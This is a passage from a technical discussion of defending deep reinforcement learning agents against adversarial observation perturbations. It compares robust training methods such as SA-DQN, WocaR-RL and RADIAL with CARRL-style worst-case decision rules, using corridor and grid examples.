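Training also works better with images. SA-DQN and RADIAL work on Atari screens, where the networks are too large for CARRL's linear bounds, though their protection is mostly limited to small changes in pixels. According to Sun and Zheng, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN fail at larger budgets because the interval bounds used in their training become loose and because the penalty pushes the network to prefer the same action across more states than it can handle.

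The strongest argument for training is that it can prepare an agent for an attacker who never stops. WocaR-RL learns values that account for interference at later steps, and ATLA trains the agent against an attacker that plans over whole episodes. A worst-case rule that uses ordinary Q-values does not account for later interference, so a robot can wait forever even though every certificate is correct. But this protection depends on how good the training is. WocaR-RL's network may be wrong about states the agent seldom visits, and ATLA's agent may meet a stronger attacker than the one it trained against.

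Sun and Zheng also object that SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN choose their actions from true states during training but from perturbed ones in use. They suspect that this mismatch is part of why both methods scored worse than an ordinary DQN on their map, even without an attack. Their own method therefore uses the worst-case rule in both training and use. The CartPole result suggests that such consistency isn't always necessary, because the rule worked better on ordinary weights than on weights fine-tuned with it.

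### A network that imitates the worst-case rule

The distinction between the two kinds of defence is less deep than it looks. Once the Q-values and the budget are fixed, a worst-case rule without memory always gives the same action for the same observation o:

π(o) = the action a that maximises min over s in the ε-ball around o of Q(s, a)

The decision rule defines an ordinary policy, so another network could learn it. A developer could run the rule on many observations, record its choices and train a student network to reproduce them. The student would then take its highest-rated action, with no extra computation.

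In the corridor example, the greedy rule passes the pedestrian on the left whenever the reported distance from the left-hand wall is more than 0.9 metres. With a budget of 0.4, the exact worst-case rule does so only above 1.15 metres. A student would only have to learn this threshold to act exactly like the worst-case rule, and it would be equally vulnerable to attack. It would still count as a training-time defence, because its protection remains when the agent has only its weights and the greedy rule.

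Some existing methods separate learning values from learning robust choices. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) splits a DQN into a Q-network and a student network that chooses the actions. Only the student has to be robust, so robustness training hardly affects the Q-values. *CAMP in the Odyssey* reports that adding a robustness penalty directly to the usual training loss made a network overestimate its Q-values. CAMP avoids this by training a reference network in the usual way, then training the main network to imitate it while also learning to be robust. Neither method copies the worst-case rule, but both suggest that a student could learn robust behaviour without distorting the Q-values on which that behaviour is based.

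Three differences would remain between the rule and a perfect student. One is the point at which the owner sets the budget. A student trained for a budget of 0.4 metres has 1.15 metres built into its weights, so a better sensor would require a new student. The developer could make the budget an extra input to the network, but would then have to choose the range of budgets before training.

Another difference is when the bounds are computed. CARRL computes them while the robot is running, and only for the readings it receives. The developer of a student has to compute them in advance for a large sample of possible readings. At CARRL's speed on the pedestrian task, a million observations would take about half an hour. Speed matters less before deployment, so the developer could use exact bounds that would be far too slow to compute on a moving robot. In the corridor, a student trained on the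 exact rule would correctly go right, whereas CARRL's loose bounds send the robot left.

The worst-case rule and the student still differ in what can be proved about them. A guarantee for the worst-case rule holds at every observation, because the agent carries out the calculation each time. A student may copy the rule correctly on 99.9% of observations and still be wrong somewhere within an attacker's reach. Li and colleagues made the same point about Q-values with a small average error. To certify the student's action, the agent would have to keep the original Q-network and compute its bounds at each step, which is the computation the student was meant to remove.

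A worst-case rule with a belief set is harder to imitate because its choice depends on earlier readings and actions, so the student would also need a memory.

### When both rules choose the same action

If the greedy action g is the best one at every state in the ε-ball, the exact worst-case rule also picks g, apart from ties, so the rule is unnecessary. At the state where g's value is lowest, every other action is worth no more than g, so no other action can have a higher worst-case value.

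SA-DQN trains an agent to keep the same action when its observations are slightly perturbed. In Pong, Zhang and colleagues could prove that no perturbation of up to 1/255 would change any of the agent's actions. With accurate observations, adding the exact worst-case rule at that budget would therefore have left the agent's actions unchanged. Under attack, the worst-case rule could still choose a different action from the ordinary greedy rule, because it covers all states within 1/255 of the false observation. Some of these can be up to 2/255 from the true state, which is outside the range of the proof.

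Flat Q-values have a similar effect. Suppose that no action's value anywhere in the ball is more than η below its value at the observation o. If the greedy action g leads every other action a at o by more than η, then

min Q(s, g) ≥ Q(o, g) − η > Q(o, a) ≥ min Q(s, a)

where each minimum is over the ball. Both rules then choose g. In the corridor with a budget of 0.05, no value falls by more than 0.05 and going left leads by 0.4, so the rules agree. With a budget of 0.4, the value of going left can fall by 0.6, which is more than its lead, and the exact worst-case rule goes right.

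If training makes the values completely flat, η is zero and the worst-case calculation adds nothing. Whether flat values are correct depends on the task. A change of one grey level in an Atari image carries almost no information about the game, so a good network's values should not respond to it. Moving a pedestrian by 40 centimetres can change which side is safe, so a network with flat values there has learned the wrong values, and neither decision rule can recover the missing information.

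### When one reading needs two different actions

Even perfect Q-values and exact bounds can't identify the right action if the same reading could come from states that need opposite actions. For example, the pedestrian may stand on one of two spots while the attacker reports the point halfway between them. If the robot has to pass now, each side is worth either 1 or −0.25, depending on where the pedestrian is. The worst-case rule scores both sides at −0.25, so it doesn't favour either, and no amount of training would let a network work out which spot the reading came from.

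A robot that tosses a coin would earn 0.375 on average wherever the pedestrian is, as long as the attacker can't predict the toss. No policy that uses only this reading can guarantee a higher average. Better results require either more information, such as earlier readings or a second sensor, or an action that works in both cases, such as the detour worth 0.9. The worst-case rule selects the detour immediately when it is available, and a network could learn to take it.

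### Using both defences

An agent can combine robust training with a worst-case decision rule, since neither defence replaces the other. Training with interval bounds, as in RADIAL, favours networks with narrow output ranges, which should also tighten the bounds that CARRL later computes. Similarly, robustly trained networks received much larger certificates than ordinary ones under smoothing.

Combining pessimistic training with a worst-case decision rule can also make an agent too cautious. On the continuous grid without an attacker, the worst-case rule earned 4.4 with PB-GT's Q-values but 2.9 with the pessimistic ones, which already allowed for the worst case. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* similarly found that the guaranteed reward of smoothed policies rose with risk-averse training, then fell when the training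 became too risk-averse. On the small grid, by contrast, pessimistic training improved the worst-case rule's results with and without an attack. A developer would have to test the combination on the intended task, with attackers trained against the whole agent.

Any fixed combination may also suit some attacks better than others. Sun and Zheng suspect that no single policy is best against every kind of attack, and propose adjusting a trained policy to the actual attack with data collected after deployment. By then, the agent no longer sees true states, and the attacker can influence what it learns.

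### Caution only when the reading is ambiguous

Much of the performance lost to the worst-case rule comes from using it when nothing is wrong. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore propose using it only when the belief set is large or the best two actions have similar Q-values, and using the greedy rule otherwise. They haven't tested this, and their results suggest that both signals could mislead the agent.

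On the small grid, the belief set averaged 3.6 cells with accurate readings and 2.5 under attack. An agent that became cautious when the set was large would therefore be cautious more often without an attack than during one. It would still incur most of the loss that occurs without an attack, and it could lose protection when attacked.

The gap between the best two actions has a different weakness, because the agent measures it at the reported state and the attacker chooses the report. In the corridor, at a reading of 1.1 metres, going left beats the next-best action by 0.4, so the agent would use the greedy rule. But if the pedestrian is really 0.7 metres from the wall, going left is worth 0.6 less than going right. An attacker who knew the threshold would look for a false reading that puts the gap above it.

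A safer test would use the greedy rule only if the greedy action is the best one at every state in the belief set. But the exact worst-case rule already picks that action in those cases, so this test wouldn't make the agent any less cautious. It could only correct mistakes caused by loose bounds. To act differently from the exact rule, an agent has to accept an action with a lower worst-case Q-value.

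Accepting that risk may be sensible, since a robot that avoids every small loss may never reach its goal. The agent could limit the risk by computing the most that the greedy action might lose at any state in the belief set. If that loss is below a limit the owner has chosen, the agent takes the greedy action, and otherwise it applies the worst-case rule. With a limit of 0.1, the robot in the corridor would still go right, because going left could lose 0.6. An attacker couldn't defeat this test just by choosing a reading with a large lead, because the bound also covers the true state. The test would save no time, however, because the agent would have to compute the bounds before deciding whether to be cautious.
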